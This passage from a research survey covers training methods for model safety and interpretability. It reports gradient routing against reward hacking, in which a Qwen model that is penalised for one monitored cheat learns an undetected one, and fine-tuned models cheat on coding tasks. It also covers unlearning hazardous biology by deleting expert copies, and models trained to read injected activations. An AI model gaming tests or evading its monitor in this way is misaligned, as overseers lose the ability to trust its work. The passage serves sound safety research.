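With Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic task, the monitor could detect only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised that one, the model learned a different method and used it in about 26% of attempts. With routing, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero after they deleted the adapter, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Training the same two adapters without routing left cheating at about 22%, so the extra weights alone don't explain the result. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating, routing did no better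 than inoculation prompting.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding examples. Half of the examples contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model never did so on 99 test tasks. The model without fine-tuning cheated on about 30% of them, and the model fine-tuned without routing cheated on about 80%. Each method had only one training run, and the differences were unclear without that prompt. The routed model may also have been ignoring its instructions, since the prompt told it to cheat.

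Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, move existing knowledge inside trained mixture-of-experts models, where a *router* sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. They copy the experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and weaken the originals. Training on hazardous text then updates only the copies. On ordinary text, the code makes the copies unavailable before the router chooses, so the model must rely on the original experts. Finally, the researchers delete the copies and apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

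In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Most of the drop remained after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, which raised accuracy on the biology test from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

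### Train a model to read injected activations

Researchers can also fine-tune a language model to describe activations in words, which Barez and colleagues call *LatentQA*. They record an activation from one model, insert it into the input or a layer of a second model, the *reader*, and ask the reader a question about it, such as what the first model's input text was about. They train the reader on the correct answer with the usual next-word loss. The reader can start as a copy of the first model.

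The injected activation is normally a stored constant, so the gradient reaches the reader's weights but not the model under study. If the code kept the activation attached to the computation graph, training could also change that model to make its activations easier to describe. The reader would then look more accurate, but its accuracy would no longer apply to the model the researcher set out to study.

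*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained readers on a diverse set of tasks. The readers could answer kinds of questions they weren't trained on, and they matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on model-auditing benchmarks. The experiments included models with emergent misalignment.

A reader might give fluent answers by guessing what is usually true from the wording of the question, barely using the activation. One control is to train a second reader on the same questions and answers but with the activations shuffled between examples. If it does equally well, the activations contributed nothing to the first reader's performance.

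*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) used this kind of control in a related experiment without language. A small artificial system switched off its own components, alone and in pairs, recorded the effects, and learned to predict the effects of combinations it hadn't tried. Its average error was 0.0138. When Tomaszewski shuffled which effect belonged to which pair, the error was 0.0740, so the predictions depended on what each change had done. The system identified components that could stand in for one another, but it didn't reliably identify pairs that work only in combination. Its predictions also didn't lead to significantly better decisions than remembering the measured effects.

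Training a language model to report changes to its own activations would combine these ideas. The researcher would add a randomly chosen concept vector on some training examples and nothing on others, and train the model to say whether anything was added and what it was. Layers before the injection can't know the answer, so the layers after it have to learn to detect the vector. Several controls would be needed:

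- Examples with no injection, to measure false alarms.
- Random vectors of the same length, to show whether the model recognises the concept or only notices a disturbance.
- Concepts held out from training, to show whether it has learned more than a fixed list of vectors.
- Questions whose answer the injected concept shouldn't affect. A vector for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write "ocean" about anything, so naming the concept isn't enough to show that the model detected a change.

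### Compare what each method requires

| Method | What the gradient must pass through | What stays frozen | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention training | The swap, and both runs | Nothing | The network runs without swaps |
| Distributed alignment search | The layers after the swap, and the swap itself | The whole model | The learned direction serves as a measurement |
| ReFT | The layers after the intervention, and the intervention itself | The whole model | The intervention has to stay |
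| Latent adversarial training | The layers after the perturbation in both steps, and the layers before it in the defence | The weights during the attack, the perturbation during the defence | The model runs without perturbations |
| Gradient routing | The ordinary network, with masks | Weights outside the chosen part, for labelled data | The researcher deletes the chosen part |
| Reading injected activations | The reader's layers after the injection | The stored activation and the model that produced it | Every question needs a new injection |

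The program in IIT and the monitor in Ward and colleagues' method only supply labels, so they don't have to be differentiable. They can be ordinary code, a human judgement or a commercial model. But the attack in LAT needs gradients through the model itself, so it can't run through an interface that returns only text.

Whether the intervention is still needed after training also affects how easily others can use the model. Any inference engine can run a network trained with IIT or LAT, because the result is an ordinary set of weights. ReFT needs an engine that can change activations. A model trained to read another model's activations needs such an engine too, along with access to those activations. With gradient routing, the researcher can keep a full model for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. Anyone who has the reduced version can still try to train the missing ability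 back in, so the relearning tests matter as much as the scores immediately after deletion.
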